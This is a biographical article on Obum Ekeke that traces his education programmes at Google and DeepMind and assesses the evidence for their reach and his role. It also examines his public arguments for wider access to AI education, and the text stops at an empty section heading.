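# Obum Ekeke: career in computing and AI education at Google and DeepMind

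## Education and work at Google before DeepMind

Obum Ekeke leads education partnerships at Google DeepMind, the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London. In an education partnership, a company works with schools, universities and charities to fund or design teaching, scholarships or courses. Before joining the laboratory, he spent twelve years at Google, where he ran education programmes, many of them in Africa. He received an OBE, a British state honour, in 2022 and appeared on a 2019 Financial Times list of influential ethnic minority leaders in technology, according to *Obum Ekeke*, his speaker profile for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference.

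DeepMind began in the UK in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Ekeke was still signing posts for Google in October 2017 and had joined DeepMind by June 2020, so he stayed within the same corporate group when he changed jobs. In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's own AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. The dates for DeepMind's founding, purchase and merger come from Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*.

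### Degrees and early career

Ekeke holds an MSc and an MBA. *Membership of Council 2024-25* (Morris, 2024), the University of Essex's register of its governing body, lists him as a member with both degrees after his name. It gives no subject, university or year for either. An MSc usually follows a first degree, but neither the register nor the conference profile lists one.

Ekeke's working life before Google is also poorly documented. Morris puts Ekeke's career at more than twenty years as of August 2024, so it began in 2004 or earlier. His twelve years at Google ended between October 2017 and June 2020, so they began between late 2005 and mid-2008. If these round numbers are roughly right, he worked for at least a year, and possibly several, before joining Google. Neither Essex nor the conference organisers name an employer for that time.

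The University of Essex describes Ekeke's Google years in one sentence of its announcement of new council members, stating that he led international programmes in education and technical skills with universities, non-governmental organisations and governments. Morris repeats the sentence almost word for word, so they count as one source. Further detail has to come from posts that Ekeke signed on Google's blogs. These are good evidence of his job title when each was published and of the programme he spoke for, but weaker evidence of results, because the figures are Google's own and the posts were written for publicity.

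### University programmes in Africa

Ekeke signed the first of these posts, dated 1 August 2011, as a member of "Talent & Outreach Programs, Sub Saharan Africa". He had been at Google for at least three years by then. In the post, which Google (2011) published on its Africa blog, he introduced the company's first 17 student ambassadors in South Africa, who came from five universities and studied subjects ranging from law to chemistry. They had met in Johannesburg that July for two days of training in Google's products and in planning campus events, and each went home with a phone donated by Samsung. The program had started earlier that year in Ghana and Nigeria, with 47 ambassadors from 13 universities.

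Each ambassador was a student who served for a year as a go-between, learning about Google's products, running events on campus and helping Google's staff understand the university. Chukwuemeka Afigbo, a colleague of Ekeke's who managed outreach in the region, reported in *Want to become a Google Student Ambassador?* (2013) that the scheme grew in its second year from 6 countries to 12 and from 28 universities to 97, with 160 ambassadors. In UCT News' *Scaling the search engines summit* (2012), the University of Cape Town provides an outside check on the scale, reporting that it sent three of the 170 students who gathered in Nairobi in June 2012.

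By that summer Ekeke's title was Regional Program Manager for university programmes and outreach. Ekeke (2012) described the summit as three days of sessions on Google's classroom software, mapping and search, along with bowling and a talent night. He wrote that the worldwide programme had more than 1,000 students in 65 countries, a 150 per cent increase that implies about 400 ambassadors the year before. About one in six of the new ambassadors was in sub-Saharan Africa.

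The African ambassadors' best-documented activity was mapping campuses with Google Map Maker, which let members of the public add places to Google Maps. According to *Students in Africa put their universities on Google Maps* (Ekeke and Arabu, 2012), ambassadors at 65 universities in 11 countries trained over 2,000 students to use it, an average of about 30 per university. The students then spent a week plotting departments, lecture theatres, hostels and cafeterias. This gave newcomers a usable campus map and provided Google with map data that its staff did not have to collect. UCT News listed both liaison and promoting Google's products among an ambassador's duties. The programme was partly education and partly marketing, and Google's own posts barely distinguished between the two.

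Another programme, the Google Online Marketing Challenge, was openly about advertising. It gave each student team $250 of credit on Google's advertising system and three weeks to improve a local business's campaign. In his post on the 2012 results, Ekeke reported that about 47 teams from 26 universities in 10 sub-Saharan African countries took part, out of 11,000 students worldwide. Eight of those teams reached the top 60, including two finalists. That is a strong result for the region, but five of the eight came from the University of Ibadan in Nigeria and had the same lecturer, so it may owe more to one good coach than to the programme's reach.

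### Google Educator Groups

Google Educator Groups are local communities of teachers who help one another use technology in class. Google created them in 2014, according to *What are Google Educator Groups?*. That July, Dhawan, who headed Google's education outreach in India, invited any teacher, professor or principal to join a group or start one. Members talked through Google's social network and video calls, and met in person. India already had groups in more than six cities.

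How groups formed is easiest to follow in South Africa, where Google announced the scheme at a teachers' conference in Johannesburg as part of a worldwide launch. SchoolNet South Africa, a non-profit company that became Google's local partner, passed on the invitation in *An exciting announcement* (2014). In late July 2014, about 25 educators spent a weekend learning to train others, under an instructor from the United States. Workshops around the country followed, and new groups formed out of them or at launches held by a recognised leader, as SchoolNet described in *Google Educator Groups (GEGs) are springing up around South Africa…*. By January 2015 the groups had 568 teachers as members, according to SchoolNet South Africa's *Report on Google Educator Groups* (2015).

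The leaders were volunteers and the teaching was face to face. According to the report, the groups were also meant to keep teachers discussing technology in their lessons and to spread awareness of what Google offered. In that respect they resembled the student ambassadors, except that the teachers ran the groups themselves. Google's *Connect with a GEG in your community* still describes them as independently managed communities whose events are free. It lists 49 groups in Japan, 41 in the United States and 19 in India, and a total of 173 across the eight countries for which it gives a figure. New groups continue to appear. GEG Ghana's *Empowering Educators. Connecting Minds. Transforming the Future* (2026) records an online launch on 21 February 2026, fifteen years after Google chose its first student ambassadors in that country.

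Ekeke's role in the groups is harder to establish. The ASU+GSV Summit calls him a co-founder and says there are groups in more than 60 countries. No other source supports the claim that he co-founded them. Dhawan, SchoolNet and Google all present the groups as Google's creation and name no founder, and none of Ekeke's signed posts from 2011, 2012 or 2017 is about them. Companies rarely credit such schemes to individual employees, so the omission does not count against him. But speakers usually supply their own conference profiles, so the title of co-founder is best read as his own account of his role.

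### Computer science for schools

Ekeke signed his next post in October 2017, five years after the one on mapping. By then he was Head of Computer Science Education Programs for the UK and Africa, and his work had changed. The ambassadors had learned to use Google's products and show them to others, whereas the programmes he now spoke for taught children to code.

Africa Code Week, which the software company SAP launched in 2015, is a yearly campaign of free coding workshops across the continent. Google gave small grants to local organisations that ran some of them. Google and the Cape Town Science Centre chose the recipients from those that applied, and the recipients held workshops for 8- to 18-year-olds between 18 and 25 October. Ekeke announced the 2017 grants twice, with slightly different figures. He wrote first on the campaign's own site on 17 October, in *Google is thrilled to support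 60 orgs in 10 African countries* (Ekeke, 2017), and then on Google's blog on 19 October, in *Making computer science accessible to more students in Africa* (Google, 2017).

| | Campaign site, 17 October | Google's blog, 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | almost 300 | more than 300 |
| Projects funded | 60 | 60 |
| Countries | 10 | 10 |
| Pupils expected | 83,810 | over 50,000 |
| Acceptance rate | just over 20% | just under 20% |
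| Average pupils per project | about 1,397 | at least 833 |

The difference in application counts matters little, since about one applicant in five got a grant either way. The pupil numbers differ widely, and neither post explains why. The figure of 83,810 is so exact that it looks like the sum of the forecasts in the 60 organisations' applications, and the lower figure may be a cautious rounding, but this is a guess.

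Both numbers are plans. Ekeke published the first the day before the workshops opened and the second on their second day, before anyone could have counted the week's attendance. They also measure how many children would take part, not how much they would learn. A child who attended one short session counts the same as one who finished a course. Among the projects Google funded two years later, some offered a single 90-minute workshop and others ten days of training. Neither announcement mentions testing what pupils could do before and after.

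The projects also varied widely in size. Of those Ekeke picked out on Google's blog, one planned to teach more than 300 girls in Kenya who had escaped child marriage, another more than 500 teenagers from poor areas of Nigeria, and a third 1,700 children at nine South African schools. Two of these are well below the average of 1,397, so a few much bigger projects must have raised it. Most of the grants also went to just three of the 10 countries. Of the 60 recipients on Ekeke's list, 28 were in Nigeria, 13 in South Africa and 11 in Kenya, which left eight for the other seven countries.

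Later totals help only a little in establishing how many children took part. Intelligent Tech Channels' *Africa Code Week 2018 receives significant Google support* (2018) reported that the 2016 and 2017 grants together reached 90 organisations and more than 100,000 young people. If 60 of those grants were for 2017, the other 30 were for 2016. To reach the combined total, the 2016 projects would have needed only about 16,000 pupils if the higher forecast for 2017 was right, or up to 50,000, some 1,700 per project, if the lower one was. The smaller number is closer to what small local groups can manage, which slightly favours the higher forecast, provided the total is based on attendance and not on adding up forecasts again.

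The grants continued and grew. Africa Code Week's *ACW 2019* (2019) reports that since 2016 they had gone to 154 organisations in 18 countries and reached more than 200,000 young people. The yearly grants add up to 198 (90 over the first two years, then 53, then 55), most likely because many organisations won more than once. One South African foundation on Ekeke's 2017 list was taking part for the fourth year in a row.

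Ekeke's announcements show that he was publicly responsible for the African side of the scheme, but not how much of it he designed. Google ran a similar scheme in Europe that autumn. Gebhardt (2017) announced it in *Google sponsors 60 EU Code Week projects* three weeks before Ekeke's announcement, in nearly the same words, with "Europe" in place of "Africa". Google funded 60 of almost 500 European applications, about 12 per cent, which was a lower share than in Africa. The shared wording suggests a company-wide programme with regional heads.

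The British half of his job included a grant for training teachers. England had made computing part of the school curriculum in 2014, and many of the people teaching it had no training in the subject. Google's *Investing £1 million in training for computing teachers in the U.K.* announced a grant from Google.org, the company's charitable arm, to the Raspberry Pi Foundation, the British Computer Society and the National STEM Learning Centre. Over three years, they would offer free online courses and workshops to thousands of teachers of 11- to 16-year-olds in England, especially in disadvantaged areas. Google engineers would volunteer to help with the online courses.

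Google based its case for the grant on a Royal Society report, which it cited as showing that only 11 per cent of pupils studied computer science for GCSE, the exam taken at 16. Neowin's *Google is investing £1m to train UK computing teachers* added that only 46 per cent of secondary schools had offered the course in 2015-16. It quoted Ekeke speaking for Google about the grant, in the same words as the company's announcement. Unlike the Code Week forecasts, the payment was confirmed by the charity that received it. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *A world-class computing education* acknowledged £1 million and practical support from Google towards free online courses for teachers.

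## His posts at DeepMind and the programmes he worked on

Ekeke moved from Google to DeepMind in September 2019, according to his entry in Inclusive Boards' *IB100* (2019), the Financial Times list of technology leaders. The date is probably right, because the list came out within four months of the move. The entry puts his time at Google at over twelve years, so he had started there by September 2007. His last job there covered computer science and digital skills programmes in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The entry also names where he studied, which the Essex register omits. He has a Higher National Diploma, a vocational qualification, from Yaba College of Technology in Lagos, an MSc from City, University of London, and an MBA from Imperial College Business School.

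His first title at DeepMind was Global Lead for University Relations and Educational Partnerships. He still had nearly the same title when the University of Alberta (2021) quoted him that February. By 2022, when DeepMind launched a programme for British schools, he was Head of Education Partnerships. The change may have been a promotion or just a new title for the same job.

The latest firmly dated source for the newer title is a post he signed in August 2024. The podcast hosts Sarlin and Kornell introduced him with the same title in *New Year, New Ideas with Google Part 4*. The episode has no clear date, but its name and its use of "Google DeepMind" place it around the start of 2024 at the earliest.

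It is uncertain whether he still held the post in December 2026. A colleague, Melanie Eusebe, wrote the company's foreword to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI Global impact report* (2026), which covers a schools programme that Ekeke had earlier been the spokesman for. She also co-signed Google's March 2026 announcement of AI courses for Africa. Her title there was AI in Society Pillar Lead, which sounds broader than his, so she may be his senior rather than his replacement.

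### Postgraduate scholarships

DeepMind already had scholarships when Ekeke joined. They began in 2017 with eight master's students in the UK and the United States, according to DeepMind's *Breaking down global barriers to access* (2020). The aim was to help students from groups underrepresented in AI.

DeepMind funded scholarships through universities, which chose the students. In 2020, for example, it paid for four master's and two doctoral scholarships in computing at Imperial College London. Mapp explained in *New DeepMind scholarships create AI study opportunities for postgraduates* that each award covered fees and living costs for the whole course, which could last four years for a doctorate. Scholars also received a DeepMind mentor, invitations to industry events and a grant to attend one international research conference a year. Queen Mary University of London's *DeepMind scholarships*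 also lists an equipment allowance.

Eligibility for the DeepMind scholarships depended on the university. For 2021–22, the University of Oxford limited its four places to UK residents in at least one of several groups, including women, people of Black or minority ethnic origin and people from areas where few go to university (*DeepMind Scholarships awarded*). Imperial College London required candidates for 2024 entry to be women, members of an underrepresented ethnic minority, or both (*DeepMind scholarships*). In South Africa, the University of the Witwatersrand planned to look for strong technical students from African countries who could not otherwise afford the course, according to Wits Vuvuzela's *AI company advances machine learning with masters scholarships* (2021).

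DeepMind welcomed more than 50 scholars in 2020 and announced that it would extend the scheme to Bulgaria, Colombia, Greece, Poland, Romania, South Africa and Turkey, as well as Canada and France. The University of Toronto (2021) introduced its first four scholars the following April. Around the programme's fifth anniversary, in 2022, the total had passed 335, and DeepMind expected up to 115 new scholars at 26 institutions in 13 countries, according to DeepMind's *The pursuit of AI education*. Ekeke was in post for the 2020 intake and everything after it. The rise from eight scholars to more than 50 began before he arrived, and without figures for 2018 and 2019 it is impossible to tell how much of it came after he joined.

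Other organisations now run much of the scheme. According to Google DeepMind's *Making AI more accessible for the next generation*, for 2026 the Martingale Foundation handles the master's scholarships in the UK, the Institute of International Education administers those elsewhere, and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) offers its own. Host universities outside the UK still select candidates. At Stellenbosch University in South Africa, applicants for the master's course starting in January 2027 were automatically considered for nomination if they applied by 15 August 2026.

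The stated purpose has also changed. In November 2023, Google DeepMind's *Empowering the next generation for an AI-enabled world* described both the scholarships and the fellowships as support for people from underrepresented groups. The company's current education page describes the scholars only as talented students and does not mention such groups. Individual universities or administrators may still apply similar criteria.

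There is little evidence of the scholarships' results. DeepMind has reported the number of scholars, but not how many finished their degrees, went into AI research or would have studied anyway. Mapp cited a 2019 survey in which 70 per cent of doctoral students in Imperial's engineering faculty said they could not have studied without their scholarships. But the survey covered scholarships of every kind, and it included only doctoral students, while most of the DeepMind awards at Imperial were for master's degrees. Eloise Withnell, one of the first Imperial scholars, said the award helped her change career and win a doctoral place. Her experience may not be typical, because a university publicising a gift is likely to pick a scholar who did well.

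### Fellowships and research placements

The academic fellowships support people at the next stage, after a doctorate. Google DeepMind pays universities to employ early-career researchers in AI and related sciences, and its senior researchers mentor them. The fellows choose their own research without direction from the company. Seven UK universities had started such programmes by the time Google DeepMind published *We work to make AI more accessible to the next generation*, an earlier version of its education page.

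Since 2023 the company has also funded summer research placements for undergraduates through a scheme called Research Ready. Universities run workshops and give the students money and accommodation during their placements. The scheme started with six universities, including New York University, and ran at 11 in summer 2026. Those named for 2026 are all in the UK. The Royal Academy of Engineering and the Hg Foundation joined as funders in 2025. Google DeepMind does not mention Ekeke in its descriptions of the fellowships and placements, though both are in the field his title covers.

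### Courses in British state schools

DeepMind was already working with a few school charities, including Chess in Schools and Communities, when it published *Strengthening the AI community*, which advertised scholarships for 2020–21. In 2022 it set up a larger programme with six charities and social enterprises. The Raspberry Pi Foundation would write new lessons about AI, and the other five would get money and volunteers to add AI to what they already taught. *Supporting the next generation of AI leaders*, DeepMind's announcement of the programme, set a target of reaching over 100,000 young people and over 500 schools, more than a tenth of UK secondary schools. In it, Ekeke said that a career in AI felt out of reach for many young people.

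The Brilliant Club, a charity that helps less advantaged pupils get into competitive universities, was almost certainly one of the five, because Ekeke's statement for the charity's announcement repeats part of his statement for the six-partner launch. The Brilliant Club said DeepMind paid for 3,500 pupils aged 14 to 18 to take courses in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The charity matched state schools with doctoral researchers, who each designed and taught a course based on their own research. The courses did not have to be about AI, and the charity's examples included one on how many engineers it takes to make ice cream and another on being human in an age of machines. DeepMind employees gave separate online talks about AI degrees and careers.

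The charity justified the work by saying that 3 per cent of disadvantaged young people reached the most competitive universities, against 33 per cent of the most advantaged. A fair test would be whether pupils on the courses went on to those universities more often than similar pupils who did not take them. The announcement came too early to include such a comparison, and it describes no plan to make one.

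The 3,500 places also cover only 3.5 per cent of DeepMind's target of 100,000 young people. Most of the rest had to come from the other partnerships, including a 30-week course combining AI and chess and support for eight groups of schools through the charity STEM Learning. A combined total hides large differences in what each pupil received, and neither DeepMind nor The Brilliant Club gives a final count to compare with the target.

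### Experience AI

The lessons that the Raspberry Pi Foundation wrote with DeepMind became Experience AI, the largest programme Ekeke has spoken for. It provides free lesson plans, slides and videos that teachers of 11- to 14-year-olds can use without a technical background. More than 20 DeepMind volunteers helped shape the material, and the first lessons came out in April 2023.

Demand from abroad led to a second stage. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced £1 million to translate and adapt the lessons and train teachers, and named prospective partners in Romania, Canada and Kenya. Ekeke supplied a statement for that announcement too. Google.org added $10 million in September 2024 for work in 17 countries. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Impact of Experience AI* counts 16 additional countries. The UK may be the seventeenth, since Google.org also pays for teacher training there.

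Google.org funds the Raspberry Pi Foundation, which works with an organisation in each country to train the teachers who give the lessons. The funders depend on these teachers to use what they have learned. In the UK, Parent Zone runs free training sessions for teachers, both in person and online, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Insights from a teacher trainer*.

The published figures have risen, but they measure different things. Google DeepMind reported over 200,000 students reached by November 2023. Its education page previously reported that educators had used the material in 150 countries, and now reports 180 countries and 19 languages. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI* (2026), published in April, reported more than 700,000 downloads, partners in 38 countries and more than 30,000 trained educators. It estimated that those educators "can reach" 2.9 million young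 people.

That last figure measures how many young people the trained educators could reach. It equals about 97 young people per educator, and the Foundation's forecast for the end of 2026, 45,000 educators and 4.4 million young people, gives almost the same ratio. This suggests that the Foundation multiplied the number of teachers by a typical number of pupils. If so, a trained teacher would add nearly a hundred children to the total whether they taught the full course to every class or never gave a lesson.

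Google DeepMind has since published a higher forecast of more than 50,000 trained educators in over 45 countries by the end of 2026. To reach that from April's figure of 30,000, the partners would have to train around 2,500 a month, about three times their average of about 830 over the first three years. This is possible because the programme has many more partners now than it did at the start.

When the Foundation asked participants what they had gained, 93 per cent of educators said the training had increased their knowledge of AI concepts, and 87 per cent said they were more confident teaching them. Among students, 89 per cent said they better understood what AI and machine learning are, and 87 per cent said they better understood AI's benefits and risks. In its summary, the Foundation does not give the number of respondents or the response rate, or mention any test of knowledge or comparison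 with pupils who had not taken the lessons.

These results are an encouraging sign that the people who answered liked the lessons. Teachers who had been nervous about the subject seem to have valued ready-made material, and the individual accounts fit that. John Pierce, a primary school teacher in Kenya, told the Foundation that he had thought AI was complicated, and that his pupils now ask when their computer classes are. But people often overestimate what they have learned from a course they enjoyed, and satisfied users are more likely to fill in a survey. A short test before and after the lessons, given to a known sample of classes, would be much better evidence. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI receives global recognition from UNESCO* describes the prize that UNESCO gave the programme in 2025, but the prize is a judgement of quality and does not measure learning either.

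### AI study in Africa

Ekeke had spent much of his time at Google on African programmes. About a year after he joined DeepMind, Stellenbosch became the first African university to receive the company's scholarships. Engineering News' *DeepMind grants first postgraduate AI scholarships at Stellenbosch University* reported eight awards for students starting in 2021, five for master's degrees and three for doctorates, open to applicants from across sub-Saharan Africa. The University of the Witwatersrand and Makerere University in Uganda followed. Ekeke (2024) reported in *A new generation of African talent brings cutting-edge AI to scientific challenges* that, by August 2024, three African universities had used DeepMind's money to offer more than 40 postgraduate scholarships.

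Most of that post concerned a bigger project, a master's degree in AI for science at AIMS in Cape Town. Google DeepMind gave AIMS $4.5 million, and the one-year residential course began in 2023. AIMS offers the scholarships and teaches the course. It designed the curriculum with advice from Google DeepMind and four scientific groups, two working on the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope and two on epidemics. The grant also helps pay for equipment and computing power, and the company's researchers and engineers act as mentors.

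The first graduates' subjects reflect those partners. Diffo Mboudjiho Annette Dariose, from Cameroon, wanted to isolate faint radio signals from the early universe in the telescope's data. Olivier Mahumawon Adjagba, from Benin, was working on dengue fever forecasts, and told the company that he could not have afforded the course without his scholarship. Béria Chingnabé Kalpélbé, from Chad, hoped to apply AI to farming.

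The course is meant to support 160 African students by July 2027, or about 40 in each of four yearly groups. If the grant covers all of them, it comes to roughly $28,000 per student. The programme is small and expensive compared with Experience AI, but its results should be far easier to check, because AIMS knows who its students are and can follow what they do next. Ekeke's post describes the hopes of three graduates. He wrote it in the summer they finished, too early to report much about what they went on to do.

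There is less evidence of Ekeke's involvement in two other African efforts. DeepMind researchers helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African AI researchers, and DeepMind has supported it since it began in 2017. *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* (Eusebe and Yeh, March 2026) announced new free courses in which students build and adjust a language model. Google DeepMind designed the courses with University College London, and Google.org gave the FATE Foundation $4 million to train lecturers with AIMS. Ekeke did not sign the announcement, and it does not mention him.

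### How much of the credit is his

According to his job titles, Ekeke was in charge of this work for at least five years, but the sources seldom describe what he decided or designed. He usually appears in them speaking for the company when a partner announces a gift.

| Programme | Where Ekeke appears | Others the sources credit |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships | Statements for Imperial, Toronto, Alberta and Queen Mary | Unnamed founders in 2017; Sylvia Christie |
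| Fellowships | No named role | Host universities |
| British schools programme | Statements for DeepMind and The Brilliant Club | Partner charities and tutors |
| Experience AI | Statements in 2022 and November 2023 | Raspberry Pi Foundation, DeepMind volunteers |
| AIMS master's degree | Signed the August 2024 post | AIMS and four scientific groups |
| 2026 courses for Africa | No named role | Eusebe, Yeh, University College London |

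DeepMind marked the fifth anniversary of the scholarships by interviewing Sylvia Christie, its education partnerships manager, and credited her with a leading role in their expansion. She thanked the people who started the scheme in 2017, the universities and the volunteer mentors. The interview does not mention Ekeke. Christie's job title suggests that she worked in his team, so she may have run the expansion while he set its direction and budget. She described the team as relatively new and said it had recently taken on staff to launch six new partnerships. That growth happened while Ekeke was head of the area, and it is probably the best sign of his influence as a manager.

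The education work was part of a larger unit, the Google DeepMind Impact Accelerator, which applies the laboratory's technology to social problems. Building 21's *Sam Miller*, a profile of one of the unit's co-founders, lists AI literacy and the "AI Talent Pipeline" among the unit's areas. Decisions about large grants may therefore have involved Miller and others as well as Ekeke.

The boldest claim about his career is in his profile for the ASU+GSV Summit, which credits his programmes with having "helped millions of students worldwide" to develop essential skills. The scholarships account for hundreds of people. Africa Code Week's grants had reached more than 200,000 by 2019, and Experience AI another 200,000 or so by November 2023. The total reaches millions only if one adds the estimate of how many children trained teachers could reach, or other Google programmes he may have been responsible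 for, whose numbers the profile does not give. It is quite possible that millions of pupils have sat through at least one lesson from a programme he helped to run, but the surveys of Experience AI cannot establish whether they gained skills from it.

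## What he has said about access to AI and responsible use

Ekeke has said publicly that more people should learn how AI works and that a wider range of people should build it. He has said this mostly in short statements that DeepMind or its partners published when announcing gifts. Companies usually review such statements before release, so they show the case he made for DeepMind better than they show how he reasons. A podcast interview from November 2024 is more useful, because he spoke for much of its 25 minutes and answered follow-up questions.

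### Statements in date order

In one of the earliest statements, about scholarships, Ekeke said that removing some of the financial barriers to postgraduate study, along with mentoring, would help build an AI community where everyone could take part "irrespective of their backgrounds". Queen Mary University of London published the statement under his first DeepMind title, which he no longer held by 2022.

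In 2022, when DeepMind announced its schools programme with six charities, he said that a career in AI "feels out of reach" for many young people in the UK, especially those from underrepresented backgrounds. He said that teaching them early could help break down the barriers behind "a system of inequalities". His statement for the charity The Brilliant Club is on an undated page that mentions his OBE and calls the company DeepMind, which places it between 2022 and the 2023 merger. In it he spoke of supporting future AI creators and "ensuring they truly represent the wider world", and of making science and AI feel relevant to all. Both statements end with the hope that the work would give students confidence and eventually contribute to a more inclusive field.

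He also spoke about researchers who already had doctorates. In the University of Cambridge's *Dr Peter Ochieng appointed first DeepMind Academic Fellow in Computer Science*, he said that a representative field meant "thinking beyond access at the undergraduate and postgraduate level". Ochieng's fellowship was for the 2022–23 academic year, according to a 2023 version of Google DeepMind's *Education* page.

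TechEconomy quoted Ekeke on the new AI master's degree in Cape Town, which AIMS South Africa announced on 2 February 2023 in *A new AI for Science Master's program at AIMS*. He said Africa had the world's youngest population but far too small a place in AI research. He called fixing this "the right thing to do" and critical if AI was to benefit everyone.

That November, when Google DeepMind announced that Experience AI would expand abroad, he said more inclusive teaching would help young people make better-informed decisions about AI in their daily lives and encourage "safe and responsible use of the technology". In an unsigned passage of the announcement, the company also argues that everyone must influence AI if everyone is to benefit from it.

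In 2024 he appeared at the ASU+GSV Summit in a session called *AI and the Future of Education with Google DeepMind*, which the summit lists under April. He was joined by two Google DeepMind colleagues, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and research lead Irina Jurenka, and Phil Regier of Arizona State University moderated. The summit's page for the session does not report what any of them said.

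That August, Ekeke wrote in his post on the first AIMS graduates that wider representation in AI research would bring "diverse values, perspectives, and concerns" into discussions of how AI is designed and used. He put this more strongly in a statement for the Martingale Foundation's *Martingale Postgraduate Foundation Partners with Google DeepMind to Fund Scholarships*, which invited applications until 27 October 2024. To benefit humanity, he said, AI "needs to be built and deployed by those from all backgrounds".

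The podcast interview followed within weeks. Sarlin and Kornell say in *New Year, New Ideas with Google Part 1* that they spoke to him at a Google event in California on 20 November 2024. The interview is the latest firmly dated record of him as Head of Education Partnerships. The episode also features Yossi Matias, the head of Google Research, whom Sarlin interviewed separately. The machine-made transcript garbles some of Ekeke's phrases.

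### The argument and its support

Taken together, the statements make an argument in four steps:

1. Many young people feel that a career in AI is out of reach.
2. Teaching them about AI early lowers that barrier.
3. A more varied workforce makes AI that serves more people.
4. People who understand AI use it more safely.

The fourth step does not depend on the other three. Even if no pupil went on to work in AI, the lessons could still be worth giving because they made people more careful users of it.

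Ekeke offers no evidence for the first step. DeepMind gave some in the unsigned part of its 2022 announcement, which said that 38 per cent of schools did not offer computer science at GCSE. Many schools, mostly in disadvantaged areas, also did not enter pupils for physics, biology and chemistry as separate subjects. Missing courses are a real barrier, but these figures don't show whether pupils feel that AI is for other people. Citing the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the Martingale Foundation said that people from poorer backgrounds are eight times less likely than their more privileged peers to take a master's degree, and 15 times less likely to take a doctorate. Those figures cover all subjects, but AI is probably no exception.

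He does argue for the second step in the interview with Sarlin and Kornell. He said that while DeepMind was developing Experience AI, it asked teachers what would set the lessons apart from the many resources they already had. The teachers pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They thought such work would mean more to girls and to pupils from other underrepresented groups than coding, which seemed abstract at the time and was often taught through games. Ekeke added that he had seen outbreaks of crop disease and problems in healthcare while growing up in Nigeria, and that he entered the field partly because he thought AI could change this.

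Teachers know what holds a class's attention, so their advice is decent evidence of what interests pupils, but much weaker evidence that the interest will last until they choose a degree several years later. Ekeke said the aim was for pupils to know enough to play some part in AI, even if only as users. He suggested only that a certain percentage might become curious enough to study it at university.

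His written statements rely mainly on the third step, which he asserts. It also overlaps with company language. The 2023 version of Google DeepMind's education page included a phrase about bringing "diverse values, hopes, and concerns" into the same discussions, and almost the same phrase appeared under his name a year later. He may have written the original, since he ran this area, but because of the repetition, the statements cannot count as independent support for one another.

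His best evidence for it comes from the development of LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model tuned for teaching. He told Sarlin and Kornell that the company held workshops and focus groups with teachers, students and policymakers. He said the differences of opinion between cultures and settings were an eye-opener and shaped the model. This supports the idea that a wider range of views changes a product, but the company consulted the teachers as outsiders, so it does not show that hiring a more varied staff would have the same effect.

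Peter Ochieng, the Cambridge fellow, is a better illustration, although Ekeke did not use him as one. Ochieng, who came from a lecturing post in Kenya, told the University of Cambridge that he wanted apps to work in local languages, of which Kenya and East Africa have more than 60, and that he planned to compress large AI models to run on phones with limited power. He had also experimented with a tool to help farmers diagnose disease in poultry. Someone who has lived with these problems is more likely to choose them than a researcher from elsewhere, though Ochieng is only one example.

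Part of the case for a varied workforce needs no such evidence. In his AIMS statement, Ekeke gave two reasons for widening access, that it is right and that it makes AI more useful. It is unfair to shut out talented people because they cannot afford a course, whether or not their work would have differed from anyone else's. The claim about usefulness does need testing, and in the interview he turned it into a prediction. With fair access to good AI education, he hoped to see more research breakthroughs in five to ten years, some in directions nobody was yet considering.

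He offers a reason for the fourth step but no data. He told Sarlin and Kornell that people who know how a tool is made become curious about whether it is good for society and how to use it responsibly. This is plausible, since someone who knows that a chatbot can produce false statements has a reason to check its answers. But people can know about a risk without acting on it, as when they reuse passwords.

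The survey results for Experience AI have the same gap. According to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's full impact report, 23,985 students answered the survey, and most said they knew more about AI's benefits and risks. Of the 725 educators who had taught the relevant lessons, 89 per cent agreed that pupils better understood the social and ethical issues and how to evaluate them critically. The large student sample makes the result precise, but both groups were rating understanding, and nobody recorded whether pupils checked AI's answers more often or shared less personal information with it afterwards.

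Ekeke also said he hoped learners would feel optimistic about AI, because people who understand how it is made are more likely to be optimistic, or at least better prepared. That hope conflicts slightly with teaching caution. A pupil who leaves a lesson more enthusiastic may use AI more often and check it less, and the surveys would not measure that change.

### AI in the classroom

Ekeke's main point about teachers was that they should learn how developers build AI tools before learning how to use them. He told Sarlin and Kornell that Experience AI started with this foundation, including the role of data, the ethical questions and "who makes the decision on what goes in there", and that teachers had asked for it. He also thought it would strengthen pupils' problem-solving and creativity, and that they could apply it in subjects such as biology, history and geography.

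He was hopeful about AI as a tutor. He said one-to-one tutoring could replace one-size-fits-all education, since two children can struggle with different parts of the same topic. It might also give teachers insights that help them support each child. He did not present AI as a substitute for teachers. He said they have knowledge that LearnLM's developers need, although teachers find much of it hard to put into words. Matias went further than Ekeke, predicting in a separate interview that human relationships and inspiring teachers would matter as much as ever.

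Ekeke said it was not enough for the technology to engage learners, and that the work would have failed if their results did not improve. He reported that in some pilot experiments, students who used the tutor had done better than those who did not. He gave no figures and did not say how the students were chosen, how long they used it or what they were tested on. The comparison is encouraging but has too little detail to rely on, particularly as it comes from someone helping to develop the product. Asked whether developers could try out teaching methods on simulated students, he said he had not thought about it.

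The danger he named was that AI would leave some communities behind, as earlier digital technology had, and he wanted governments, companies and others to share the work of spreading basic AI literacy. He said little about risks in the classroom. Sarlin did not ask him about cheating, false answers, children's data or pupils who let AI do their thinking, and he did not discuss them.

Others raised such problems. Libby Hills of the Jacobs Foundation, who attended the same event, told Sarah Morin, the community manager of Sarlin and Kornell's podcast, that she saw a conundrum in school products that respond to what students want at that moment, such as help with homework. Aimee Welch, a colleague of Ekeke's, named bias and invented answers as serious risks in an article for the Raspberry Pi Foundation. Gomes, Phillips and colleagues (2025) acknowledged "urgent challenges and unknowns" on Google's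 behalf in *AI and the Future of Learning*. Ibrahim and Matias are among its authors, but Ekeke is not. Google also says that its classroom tools let teachers and administrators decide when pupils may use AI and switch it off. It would be a mistake to credit Ekeke with these answers, which are the company's.

Ekeke has made no known public statement on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), catastrophic risk or regulation.

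### Who shapes the lessons and the technology

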